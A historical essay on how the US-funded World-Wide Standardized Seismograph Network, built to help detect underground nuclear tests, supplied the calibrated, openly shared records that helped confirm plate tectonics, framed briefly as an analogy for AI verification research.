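# The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network: what paying for nuclear test detection did for science, and what it suggests for AI verification

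## What did a nuclear test ban need from seismology?

The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) consisted of about 120 identical earthquake-recording stations that the United States installed around the world from 1961. The US Defense Department paid for it under Vela Uniform, a research programme begun in 1959 to detect underground nuclear explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes. Anyone could buy copies of the records cheaply, and seismologists used them in the 1960s to test plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large moving pieces. Money meant for checking a treaty thus helped pay for one of the main scientific discoveries of the century. Research on how outsiders could check that developers or states keep agreed limits on training or using AI systems might similarly benefit people who have no stake in a treaty.

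### Why underground tests were the hard case

Fallout made a test ban a public cause. In 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT), and fallout from it landed on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. By 1957 both superpowers were ready to discuss a ban, but the Soviet Union wanted testing to stop immediately, while the United States wanted formal controls in place before it signed anything. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out a control system before the diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had objected that a ban was a political matter that technical experts could not settle, but he accepted the proposal in May.

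The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 and lasted seven weeks. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty) by Richards and Zavales (1996), the delegates found most kinds of test easy to monitor. Distant instruments can pick up the sound, radio waves and radioactive debris from explosions in the air, and explosions in the sea produce sound waves in the water. A bomb exploded deep enough underground releases no debris, which leaves only the shaking of the ground to detect.

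Everything the experts knew about the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion came from one test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada in September 1957. Even the distance at which it had been detected was disputed. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the weapons, first announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 km) away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record contains numerous other signals of about the same size within the same 24 hours. Worldwide, around ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's. After picking up a faint signal, somebody therefore still had to match it with signals at other stations, work out where they came from, and decide whether the source was a bomb.

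### Waves, magnitude and first motion

An earthquake or a buried explosion sends out several kinds of wave. The fastest is the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. The S wave also travels through the interior, but more slowly, and shears the rock at right angles to its path. Seismologists call P and S waves body waves. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth and oscillate far more slowly, taking about 20 seconds per oscillation at a distant station, whereas a P wave oscillates between once every two seconds and five times a second.

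Magnitude is a measure of an event's size. For body-wave magnitude, written mb, a seismologist measures the height A of the P wave's swing and its period T, then adds a correction Q for the distance and depth of the source:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

Each additional unit on the magnitude scale means waves ten times larger. To estimate yield from magnitude, seismologists also need records of explosions of known yield, and by 1958 only one such explosion had been recorded.

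The Geneva experts could not tell a bomb from an earthquake by size alone, so they relied on first motion, the direction in which the ground at a station moves when the P wave arrives. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, so every station receives a push first, and the ground there starts by moving up. An earthquake is usually a sudden slip on a fault. If a vertical fault is seen from above, the block on the far side might jerk to the right and the block on the near side to the left. Rock ahead of each moving block is pushed, and rock behind it is pulled. The fault and a line at right angles to it divide the surroundings into four quadrants, with pushes in one diagonal pair and pulls in the other. At stations in the pull quadrants, the ground starts by moving down.

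By this rule, one trustworthy downward motion shows that an event was an earthquake, but upward motions at every station do not show that it was a bomb, because all the stations with a readable signal may lie in push quadrants. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the site of any event that first motion could not identify as an earthquake. The Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for espionage, so in practice a ban needed seismology to leave few events unexplained.

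### The Geneva system and the Hardtack data

The number of stations needed depended on the smallest bomb the system had to detect. The Western delegates estimated that the world's existing stations could detect and identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more, half of those of 5 kilotons or more, and only 5 per cent of those of 1 kiloton or more. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that reaching 90 per cent at 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations if five had to observe the first motion. The head of the Soviet delegation called that number unacceptable. He had proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced suitably for acoustic detection of explosions in the air, and maintained that ordinary earthquake stations would be enough for the rest.

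William Penney, the head of the British delegation, offered a compromise: 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers spread out over the ground, and ten ships. He expected this system to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The rest would need inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The conference recommended a network along these lines, which became known as the Geneva system. The Western experts had insisted on new posts partly because first motion is easy to fake. Switching a few wires in a seismograph makes a push appear as a pull on the record, so a country that ran its own stations could disguise its bombs as earthquakes.

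The agreement was in trouble within five months. In October 1958 the United States fired another series of tests, Hardtack II, and on 5 January 1959 its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the new data made underground tests look much harder to identify. One reason was that Rainier's magnitude had been revised from 4.25 to 4.06, because the seven best stations near the shot had given unusually large readings. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so if a bomb of a given yield makes smaller waves than expected, there are many more earthquakes it could be mistaken for. The Americans now thought the number might be ten to fifteen times the Geneva estimate.

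Noise was the other problem. The ground is always moving, and the P wave from a weak event often emerges gradually from this background motion, with no clear first motion up or down. The experts had assumed that the first motion had to be twice as large as the noise before anyone could read its direction, but the Hardtack records suggested it had to be at least three times as large. By the American estimate, the Geneva system would reach its 90 per cent at about 20 kilotons, four times the yield the conference had promised.

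When seismologists from both sides met at the end of 1959 to argue over the Hardtack data, they could not agree on how to fit a line through the points, and the data were poor enough to allow both sides' versions. The historian Barth describes the dispute from the transcripts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998). The Americans related magnitude M to yield Y (in kilotons) by M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out data from the smaller explosions and from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the shot, a range in which the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a 1-kiloton bomb the two formulas differ by about half a unit of magnitude. The American version implied 25,000 earthquakes a year as large as such a bomb, and the final Soviet version implied 3,000. The Geneva experts had said 10,000. Barth found that every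 scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. He found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments, and no instruction to the American scientists to stress disagreement.

The American assessment turned out to be much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China had between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

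### Seismology before 1960

Errors of that size were possible because seismology, despite real achievements, was a small and badly equipped science. Tripathy-Lang and Bohon's *Global seismographic networks part I* (2022) describes a network of about 30 nearly identical instruments that the British seismologist John Milne began to set up in the 1890s, and another that Jesuit colleges ran soon afterwards. Seismologists used early stations like these to work out the basic structure of the Earth's interior, with a solid inner core inside a liquid outer one. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) credits seismology with most of what anyone knew about the physical properties of the deep Earth.

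But the equipment had not kept up. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* calls the field before Vela "relatively primitive", dependent on a handful of dedicated workers with minimal resources. Locating an earthquake properly requires accurate timing, which became widely available only after the Second World War, with crystal clocks. At the end of the war most observatories still had no properly calibrated instruments, so seismologists could read a wave's arrival time but could not safely compare its size between stations. Only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology. Their paper records rarely left the building and covered a narrow band of frequencies, and a single instrument could not register both weak and strong signals. Romney put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above at 20,000 a year worldwide; the modern figure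 is about 7,500.

Better earthquake records might also inform a dispute among geologists over whether the continents had drifted across the globe. In 1960 most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea, chiefly because nobody had found a force that could drive continents through the rock of the ocean floor. A minority held that the continents had moved, even if nobody could explain how. Their evidence was the matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, and newer measurements of magnetism in ancient rocks.

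### The Berkner panel

Because of the Hardtack results, the White House looked for ways to rescue the Geneva system. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner and asked it what existing technology could do without more manned posts. The panel met on 6 and 7 January 1959 and had a first report ready on the second day.

Twelve people signed the report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959). Hugo Benioff had designed the seismograph that recorded the Hardtack shots. Jack Oliver and Frank Press were university seismologists, and Romney had analysed the test data for the Air Force. The panel also included the physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, and the statistician John Tukey, along with John Gerrard, David Griggs, Jack Hamilton, Julius Molnar and Kenneth Street. The panel considered thirteen techniques and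 picked out four.

The panel's first suggestion was to use surface waves as well as P waves. Early work at Columbia University's Lamont observatory suggested that earthquakes and explosions produce different mixtures of the two. The panel estimated, conservatively in its view, that this method alone would identify as earthquakes 25 per cent of the events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Its second suggestion was to place automatic stations 170 km apart between the manned posts in earthquake-prone areas. A 1-kiloton explosion would then produce a readable first motion at nine stations on average. The panel gave no identification rate for this network in January, but in its final report in March it claimed that such stations could identify 98 per cent of 1-kiloton events. The network would need 35 automatic stations for every manned post, and the apparatus for each station would cost $10,000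 to $30,000, not including the cost of building a road to it.

The third proposal was to give each post 100 seismometers instead of ten. Averaging over more instruments cancels some of the random noise, and the panel was reasonably certain that this would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. The last proposal was to lower seismometers several thousand feet down boreholes, away from the disturbance at the surface. This could improve the ratio by a factor of ten, but nobody had yet shown that the instruments could work at such depths.

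The panel admitted that these were informed guesses based on very little data. Its January report did not consider deliberate concealment. An enlarged panel of 17 did so in March, because physicists at the RAND Corporation had calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would press on the walls too gently to crush the rock, and would send out far weaker waves. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (Berkner, 1959) reported that a tester could cut the signal "by a factor of ten or more". Its calculation gave a factor of about 700 at the low frequencies that distant stations receive, though this was uncertain because little was known about cracks in rock. Later accounts tend to cite only the factor of ten. A 1-kiloton bomb would need a cavity 33 metres in radius, and the panel estimated that digging would cost roughly a million dollars per kiloton.

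Government agencies in Washington disagreed about what to do with the January report. Bromley Smith summarized their replies for the White House in *Note From Smith to Gray* (1959). The State Department wanted to publish the findings and show them to the Soviet delegation, which suspected that the Hardtack data were a pretext for abandoning the talks. The Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, said that the estimated gains rested largely on theory and might prove as wrong as the first estimates for the Geneva system. The only underground tests he would agree to ban were those the system could already identify, from about 20 kilotons up. The Atomic Energy Commission preferred to offer a ban on tests in the atmosphere and leave underground tests out. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was close to that proposal, prohibiting tests in the air, in space and under water.

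The panel's advice about science fared better than its advice about the control system. It told Killian that seismology had received less support than many other sciences, and that vigorous research was certain to bring improvements nobody could predict. It also revived a recommendation by the Geneva experts, which had not been acted on, to supply new instruments to the world's existing earthquake stations. The panel wrote that the United States should do this within a year, "even if it must be done unilaterally". The idea probably appealed because re-equipping observatories in friendly countries didn't require Soviet agreement and would produce earthquake data whether or not there was ever a treaty. A later report set the number of stations at 100 to 200.

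The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) lists the panel's other main requests. Universities, companies and government laboratories should research the fundamental problems of detection, but as "a single package" with one source of money, unified direction and a committee of scientists to review the work. A central laboratory should develop and test the equipment. The panel also wanted test explosions, some of them nuclear.

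### Vela Uniform and its first budgets

Most of this happened. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the Defense Department responded to the panel on 2 September 1959 by starting a research programme, and gave the money to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), then a year and a half old. A few weeks later ARPA Order 102 passed funds to the Air Force, and the Vela programme began. Its goals were to detect smaller explosions, identify them reliably, and develop ways to inspect suspicious sites, which required locating events more accurately. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, and other parts of the programme dealt with satellites. In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a large expansion. By then the plans included having the US Coast and Geodetic Survey re-equip the world's seismograph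 stations.

The size of the funding increase depends on what one counts. Richards and Zavales put national support for "pure seismology" in the United States before 1960 at about $0.7 million a year, which presumably excludes oil prospecting. They report that the Berkner panel recommended $18 million a year for research and better instruments, about 26 times as much. That figure excludes a further $12 million a year, for two years, for test explosions. They also say the government appropriated and spent money for seismology at the recommended level, but they cite a symposium from October 1960, which can cover little more than the first year.

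Barth gives a bigger multiple, writing that the Defense Department raised government funding for seismology research and development by more than a factor of 30 in the early 1960s. He takes this from a 1976 book by the seismologist Bruce Bolt and gives no dollar amounts. If Bolt started from the same $0.7 million, funding rose to more than $21 million a year. That is believable because the National Research Council counts $202 million for seismology up to 1970, or about $20 million a year, though its total includes the cost of building and running stations as well as research.

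A 1961 paper gives a much higher figure. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, reported that the programme had started at $10 million in the previous fiscal year and was now spending at a rate of about $66 million a year, which made it the country's largest project in the earth sciences. This total includes prototype detection stations and a series of underground explosions, so the 90-fold rise from $0.7 million overstates the growth in funding for seismology. The rate also may not have lasted. A history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s puts the agency's entire budget for fiscal 1961 at just over $200 million. More than $100 million of that went to missile defence and at least $19 million to each of two other programmes, leaving roughly $50 million for Vela, including its satellites. Contributions from other agencies may account for the difference. The safest estimate for seismology itself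 is about $20 million a year, up from less than $1 million.

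## How was the network built, and why could its records be compared?

Only a small part of Vela Uniform's money went into the network. ARPA paid the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency that had long run earthquake observatories, to install and manage the stations. A National Research Council committee guided the design. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the committee wanted reliable, proven instruments that needed no extensive development.

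*World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014), a guide for people who use the old records, says that seismologists had recognized the need for accurately calibrated and timed stations around the world well before the test-ban talks gave them the opportunity to build them. Suitable instruments already existed. *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN Film Chip Preservation Project* (Alejandro, Hutt, Ringler and colleagues, 2019) lists what each station received: three short-period seismometers designed by Hugo Benioff, and three long-period ones of a type that Frank Press had developed with Maurice Ewing at Lamont. Benioff and Press had both sat on the Berkner panel. Lamont had also set up long-period instruments at widely separated places in 1956 and 1957, and according to the National Academies, the network's builders later drew on experience from those stations.

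### From the ground to the paper

The network's station at Kevo, in the far north of Finland, recorded the magnitude 6.5 earthquake that struck San Fernando, California, on 9 February 1971. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which took over the network in 1973, has published a scan of one of Kevo's six sheets for that day, titled *Long-period vertical seismogram on paper*.

Kevo needed six sheets because it recorded ground motion in three directions (vertical, north-south and east-west) with two seismometers for each. One was a short-period seismometer, and the other was a long-period seismometer for slower waves.

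A seismometer has a heavy weight on a spring or hinged arm, inside a frame that stands on solid ground. When the ground moves, the frame moves with it and the weight lags behind. This relative movement generates a small electric current, which flows to a galvanometer and twists a tiny mirror. A lamp shines on the mirror, and the reflected spot of light falls on photographic paper wrapped around a drum. As the drum turns, the spot draws a line that is straight when the ground is still and swings from side to side when a wave arrives.

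The drum for a short-period seismometer moved the paper at 60 mm a minute, and the drum for a long-period one at 15 or 30 mm a minute. The sheets were 91 cm long and 29 cm wide, so one turn of the short-period drum took about 15 minutes. The spot of light moved slowly along the drum, so each turn drew a new line beside the last. A full day's short-period record had about 96 lines, roughly 3 mm apart, with a total length of 86 metres.

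A crystal clock controlled the speed of the drums and marked the time on the paper. It was accurate to one part in ten million, or about a hundredth of a second a day. Every 12 hours the equipment printed a radio time signal on the record as a check. P waves travel at about 8 km a second just below the Earth's crust, so a clock error of one second can put an earthquake several kilometres from its true position. Batteries kept the whole station running for eight hours if the power failed.

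### Why there were two period bands

A wave's period is the time it takes to complete one oscillation. How strongly a seismograph responds to a given period depends mainly on the natural periods of its seismometer and galvanometer, which are the times each takes to complete one swing when moving freely. In the short-period instruments, these were 1 second for the seismometer and 0.75 seconds for the galvanometer. In the long-period instruments, they were 15 or 30 seconds for the seismometer and 100 seconds for the galvanometer.

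The designers separated the two bands because of background noise. Ocean waves keep the ground in constant slight motion, called microseisms, mostly at periods of about 3 to 9 seconds. It is not unusual for microseisms to move the ground by one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). An instrument that magnified this motion 50,000 times would swing the spot of light by 50 mm, across more than a dozen neighbouring lines, and ruin the record. With one set of instruments tuned to shorter periods and the other to longer ones, both could be much more sensitive than a single set covering the whole range.

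This gap did little harm to research on test detection. P waves fall in the short-period band and distant surface waves in the long-period band, so every station could record both wave types that the Berkner panel had wanted to compare.

The design had other weaknesses besides the gap. Very large earthquakes make the whole Earth vibrate with periods of many minutes, and the instruments responded poorly to such slow motion. A photographic trace can also record only a limited range of wave sizes. If a station was sensitive enough to record a faint P wave from the other side of the world, a strong earthquake nearby could send the spot of light swinging over half the sheet.

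### Magnification and calibration

Magnification is the number of times larger the swing on the paper is than the movement of the ground. It varies with the period of the wave, so a figure for magnification means little unless the period comes with it. In the standard set-up that Peterson and Hutt describe, the long-period instruments had a magnification of 1,500 at the seismometer's own period. If a wave of that period moved the trace by 1.5 mm, then

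ground displacement = 1.5 mm ÷ 1,500 = 0.001 mm = 1 micrometre

On a short-period record with a magnification of 50,000 at a period of 1 second, the same 1.5 mm would mean a ground displacement of only 0.03 micrometres. For waves of other periods, a seismologist looks up the magnification on a curve.

Stations used different magnifications because some sites are much noisier than others. An operator could switch the short-period instruments between eight settings, from 3,125 to 400,000, each double the one before. The long-period instruments ranged from 750 to 6,000. Changing the setting hardly affected the shape of the response curve, so a seismologist could use one curve for every station and multiply it by a single number.

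A station's magnification makes a large difference when comparing records. Suppose the same surface wave swings the trace by 6 mm at a station with a magnification of 6,000, and by 3 mm at one with a magnification of 750. The ground moved by 1 micrometre at the first station and 4 micrometres at the second, even though the first record looks stronger.

Instruments drift as springs age and magnets weaken, so the switch setting was not enough to establish a record's true magnification. At the start and end of each record, the equipment sent a small electrical pulse of known size to the seismometer, as if pushing its weight with a known force. The pulse made a kink in the trace, whose height and shape showed how the instrument was responding that day. Both kinks are visible on the Kevo sheet. Anyone with a copy of the record could use them to work out the true magnification without contacting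 the station. The National Academies note that no earlier network had widely achieved this.

Knowing an instrument's true magnification mattered a great deal for estimating the size of a bomb. Because magnitude is logarithmic, an unnoticed error of a factor of two in magnification changes body-wave magnitude by 0.3. That doubles or halves the estimated yield under the American formula of 1959, and changes it by a factor of almost three under the Soviet formula. Averaging over many stations helps only if their errors are independent and somebody knows which instruments to distrust.

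Standardization also improved readings of first motion. Magnification doesn't affect these readings, but reversed wires turn up into down. In the Geneva talks, the Western experts had worried that a country might reverse the wires on purpose. At ordinary observatories it could happen by accident, and a researcher who knew only that a distant station had reported "down" had no way to check. Identical instruments made several checks possible. Researchers could suspect a reversal if a calibration pulse moved the trace in the wrong direction, or if a station repeatedly disagreed with its neighbours. A large underground explosion offered a direct test, because every station should record a push. If one station with a clear signal recorded a pull, its connections were probably reversed, and a seismologist could correct its other readings by swapping up and down.

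To work out a focal mechanism, seismologists mark the first motion at each station on a map and look for a pattern of four quadrants. According to the National Academies, inconsistencies fell from about 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent once the network's records became available. If those percentages refer to individual readings, a researcher with 30 stations would previously have had about six that did not fit the pattern, and would now usually have none. Researchers could also now read all the records themselves instead of combining the judgements of 30 station operators with different habits and levels of experience, so better wiring cannot have been the only reason for the improvement.

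### How a copy reached a researcher

They could do so because the Coast and Geodetic Survey had set up a copying service along with the stations. Every day, somebody at each station replaced the six sheets on the drums and developed the exposed ones in a darkroom. The equipment included a printer for duplicating records. The station then sent the sheets to a data centre in the United States, first in Washington, later in Asheville, North Carolina, and eventually in Boulder, Colorado.

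The long, narrow sheets did not suit ordinary microfilm equipment, so the centre needed a special camera system. It had to preserve fine detail and the original scale, because a researcher measuring a 1.5 mm swing would be working from a copy. The collection grew to 3.7 million pieces of film, each holding one day's record from one instrument, according to USGS's *Preserving Historic Earthquake Records and Photos of the Instruments that Recorded Them* (2019). Alejandro and colleagues date these records from 1962 to 1978 and know of two nearly complete sets, at Albuquerque and at Lamont.

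Because cheap copies were sold in one place, a seismologist in Tokyo or London studying an earthquake in Chile no longer had to persuade dozens of observatories to lend their only copy of a record. By 1983 the centre also held records from other networks. Glover and Rinehart's *Catalog of Seismogram Archives* (1983) invites seismologists "from the United States and abroad" to visit and, by prior arrangement, use the film collection for free.

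Open access to the records was part of the plan from the start. In an announcement dated 26 May 1961, the Commerce Department said that stations would send in their records "by mutual agreement" and that competent researchers "of all nationalities" would be able to examine them (reprinted by the New Mexico Geological Society in *The new U. S. Coast and Geodetic Survey Seismological Laboratory at Albuquerque*, 1961). In return, many host institutions would receive modern equipment they could not otherwise obtain.

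### Building the stations

The Survey published its specifications in November 1960 and awarded a contract early the next year. Its new laboratory near Albuquerque opened on 19 June 1961. USGS's *Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory* (2011) explains that staff had chosen the site after measuring ground noise around the United States, and that workers had blasted two tunnels into the granite there for testing instruments. The laboratory became the depot from which technicians installed and maintained the network, and the first station went into its own tunnels in October 1961. (Glover and Rinehart list three other US stations with opening dates in September, so Albuquerque may not strictly have been first.)

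The May 1961 announcement promised 125 stations in 65 countries and islands by late 1962, which proved too optimistic. Technicians installed 89 more stations by the end of 1963, averaging more than three a month, and the network was essentially complete by the end of 1967.

Sources mostly put the network's size at between 115 and 125 stations, because they count different things. The figure of 125 was the number planned, although the USGS history of the laboratory gives that number as 120. The National Academies count 123 stations "established originally". USGS's *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971) counts 115 stations in the network that year, in 61 countries and territories. Stations also closed or moved. Glover and Rinehart, for example, list Mashhad in Iran twice, for sites that opened in 1965 and 1976. A count of every site is therefore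 higher than the number that ever ran at once, and the USGS has given a total of 135 for 1961 to 1996.

Most hosts were universities and observatories that already had an earthquake station. The Survey also chose some places because they were unusually quiet or nobody was recording earthquakes nearby. It equipped the South Pole, Spitsbergen and several sites in Greenland. The 1971 article mentions sites at a castle in Italy, a police station in Iceland and an abandoned gold mine in Australia.

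Large areas had no stations. The Soviet Union and its allies declined invitations to take part, and the Soviet Union had its own standardized network. China and France also stayed out because both were developing nuclear weapons and wanted to remain free to test them. Most French-speaking African countries had no stations either. There were some exceptions. For example, Glover and Rinehart list a station at Lormes in central France from 1966.

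Canada built its own national network on the same basic plan, with three short-period and three long-period instruments at each main station. The Government of Canada's *National Seismograph Network* traces the decision partly to earthquake recording during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 and partly to Canada's wish to help monitor a test ban. The instruments came from different makers, but they were calibrated to a common Canadian standard, and the US data centre supplied film copies of records from 1962 onward. Researchers could therefore use Canadian stations alongside the American-equipped ones with little extra trouble. China began a routine exchange of records with the centre only in 1980.

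### What it cost

By 1967 Vela Uniform had contributed about $9 million to the network, according to the National Academies. US institutions had added more than $2.7 million, and foreign scientific organizations perhaps more than $6.5 million. The total, about $18 million or roughly $150,000 a station, paid for equipment, installation, and some maintenance and repair.

The Defense Department thus paid only about half. Vela Uniform would have spent $9 million in about seven weeks at the rate Bates reported in 1961. Running the network cost less than $1 million a year, including an annual visit to each station to calibrate and repair the instruments. Vela Uniform paid for this too, but began to withdraw the money in 1967.

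### What the host countries were told

Some historians describe the network as an American system for detecting nuclear tests, and say the United States presented it to the host countries as basic seismology without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. The announcement of May 1961 gives this view some support. It describes the main objective as the study of earthquakes and suggests the work might eventually make it possible to predict destructive ones. It names ARPA and the Defense Department as the funders and refers to Vela Uniform, but it calls the programme "the national program of research in seismic phenomena" and does not mention nuclear tests or any other explosions.

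Still, the purpose of Vela Uniform was public. Eisenhower had announced its expansion a year earlier, and Bates described the programme in print in 1961. Even the Commerce Department mentioned detection on 29 June 1961, less than five weeks after its first announcement. In a second announcement, about the Albuquerque laboratory, the Survey's director, Rear Admiral H. Arnold Karo, said that experiments there could help perfect a system for detecting "artificial explosions".

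At least one host government understood the connection well. Aarhus University's *Detecting earthquakes or bombs* explains that Greenland, which belonged to Denmark, was a good place to listen for explosions because it has few earthquakes. In the early 1960s, Danish scientists offered to set up a station that would link the American and Soviet networks, with the full agreement of the Danish foreign ministry, which saw the offer as a way to promote nuclear disarmament independently of the United States. The instruments also had political significance for the Soviet government. In 1961 it proposed to swap Soviet seismographs for American ones, which would give it access to the technology without putting it in debt to the United States.

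Peterson and Hutt state that the network "was not intended for the surveillance of nuclear tests" and that its role was to produce data for fundamental research. The way it worked fits that description. Employees of foreign institutions developed the paper records by hand and sent them to the United States, so the records were useless for raising a quick alarm, and a host that wanted to hide something could keep a sheet back. Any government, including the Soviet one, could also buy copies.

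Many stations were in countries around the edge of the Soviet Union and China, including Norway, Finland, Turkey, Iran, Pakistan, India, South Korea and Japan. Their instruments recorded nuclear explosions as well as earthquakes. The USGS and its partners chose the old films of 153 earthquakes and 156 nuclear events to scan first.

Most likely, the network was built for research, the Pentagon paid for that research to improve test detection, and the first public announcement mentioned only the research. "Surveillance" is too strong a word for this, but a host institution that relied only on the announcement would not have learned why the Pentagon was giving away seismographs. American officials may have been more open in private, and more so with some governments than with others.

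## How did the network's records help confirm plate tectonics?

In the early 1960s two American scientists, Harry Hess and Robert Dietz, proposed that the ocean floor is spreading. In their view, new floor forms along the mid-ocean ridges, a chain of undersea mountains that runs through all the major oceans, and old floor sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. If so, continents could move with the rock beneath them instead of ploughing through it, which removed the main objection to continental drift. Nobody could watch the sea floor move, but some of that movement happens in earthquakes, and the first ground motions recorded at distant stations show which way the rock slipped.

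### From first motions to a fault

If a fault is vertical and slips sideways, a seismologist can mark the pushes and pulls on an ordinary map and look for four quadrants. But most faults slope, and their patterns make sense only in three dimensions. USGS's *Earthquake Focal Mechanisms* describes the general method, which starts with an imaginary sphere around the point where the slip began.

For each station, the seismologist uses two angles to work out where the P wave crossed this sphere. The first is the compass direction from the earthquake to the station. The second is the take-off angle, between the vertical and the wave's initial path. A wave that reaches a distant station leaves the earthquake steeply downward and curves back up through the Earth, and published tables give its take-off angle for each distance.

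The next step is to draw the lower half of the sphere as a circle on paper. In one common projection, a take-off angle i puts the station at a distance R from the centre of a circle of radius 1, where

R = √2 × sin(i/2)

A wave that left straight down plots at the centre, one that left at 30 degrees from vertical plots about a third of the way out, and one that left horizontally plots on the edge. The seismologist marks each point as a push or a pull. With enough stations, the marks separate into regions of pushes and regions of pulls, divided by two planes at right angles called nodal planes.

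The pattern in the circle depends on the kind of earthquake. A sideways slip on a vertical fault divides the circle into quarters. If the crust is stretching, the block above a sloping fault slides down, and pulls fill the middle of the circle. If the crust is being squeezed, the upper block slides up, and pushes fill the middle.

One of the two nodal planes is the fault and the other has no physical significance, but first motions cannot show which is which. Suppose that stations to the north-east and south-west of an earthquake record pushes, while those to the north-west and south-east record pulls. An east-west fault whose northern side jerked east would produce this pattern, but so would a north-south fault whose eastern side jerked north. A seismologist needs to know something about the area to choose between them. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network gives the San Andreas fault in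 California as an easy case, because the true plane lines up with the known fault. Where nobody has mapped a fault, comparing the mechanisms of several earthquakes may reveal the fault's direction.

The Geneva experts had wanted to use the same reading to tell bombs from earthquakes, but they needed to know only whether any station had recorded a pull. A seismologist studying how the crust moves needs to know which stations recorded pushes and which recorded pulls. But research was easier than monitoring in one respect, because a researcher can choose earthquakes with clear records, while someone checking a treaty has to explain every suspicious event.

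### Two explanations for a broken ridge

The Mid-Atlantic Ridge runs roughly north-south, but in many places it is cut by fracture zones, which are long, straight belts of rough sea floor. The crest of the ridge stops at the fracture zone and continues on the other side, some distance to the east or west. Near the equator, a series of these offsets shifts the crest by a total of nearly 35 degrees of longitude.

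Followed north, the ridge crest stops at an east-west fracture zone and starts again on the other side, 300 km to the west. The obvious explanation is that the ridge was once straight, and a fault broke it and carried the northern part west. Geologists had inferred movements of up to 1,000 km from offsets like this. If the fault is still active, its northern side should still be moving west relative to its southern side.

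The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson proposed a different explanation in *A New Class of Faults and their Bearing on Continental Drift* (1965). He supposed that the two parts of the ridge had formed out of line and that both were producing new sea floor, which moves away from the crest on either side. Between the two crests, the floor just north of the fracture zone comes from the northern part of the ridge and moves east, while the floor just south of it comes from the southern part and moves west. The northern side therefore moves east relative to the southern side, even though the northern part of the ridge lies farther west. Wilson called this kind of fault a transform fault.

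To explain transform faults at a meeting in Ottawa in 1965, Wilson handed out paper diagrams of two ridges joined by a fault, with instructions to cut, fold and pull. Atwater (2001) recalls in *Essay about the power of transform faults* that everyone laughed. She was then an intern, and she understood the idea when she tried the model in her hotel room.

Wilson's explanation also implied that earthquakes should occur on only part of a fracture zone. Beyond the crests, the floor on both sides is moving in the same direction, so there should be almost no slip. The two explanations thus make opposite predictions for the example above:

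| | Simple offset | Transform fault |
|---|---|---|
| Northern side moves, relative to southern side | West | East |
| First motion at stations to the north-east, such as those in Europe | Down | Up |
| First motion at stations to the north-west, such as those in the eastern United States | Up | Down |
| Where earthquakes occur | Along the whole fracture zone | Between the two crests |

Manik Talwani and colleagues had a third view. They agreed with Wilson that the parts of the ridge had formed where they are now, but thought the main movement on fracture zones was vertical.

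### Sykes's test

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Lamont, heard about Wilson's paper in 1965 while working in Fiji. Wilson had relied on Sykes's maps of earthquakes along the ridges, but Sykes found Wilson's idea far-fetched and thought focal mechanisms might disprove it, as he told Doel (1997) in the interview *Lynn Sykes*. Early in 1966, colleagues at Lamont showed him striking magnetic evidence for sea-floor spreading. Krajick (2019), in *A seismologist present at the discovery of plate tectonics*, reports that Sykes accepted continental drift one day in late spring that year, when he worked out his first focal mechanisms for the Mid-Atlantic Ridge.

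Vela Uniform partly paid for the full study, Sykes (1967), *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, which covered 17 earthquakes between March 1962 and March 1966. Nine were on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge and three were on the East Pacific Rise, the corresponding ridge in the Pacific. Three were in East Africa and one was off northern Siberia, where the ridge system extends into continents. The last was on the Macquarie Ridge, south of New Zealand, which not all geologists accepted as a mid-ocean ridge.

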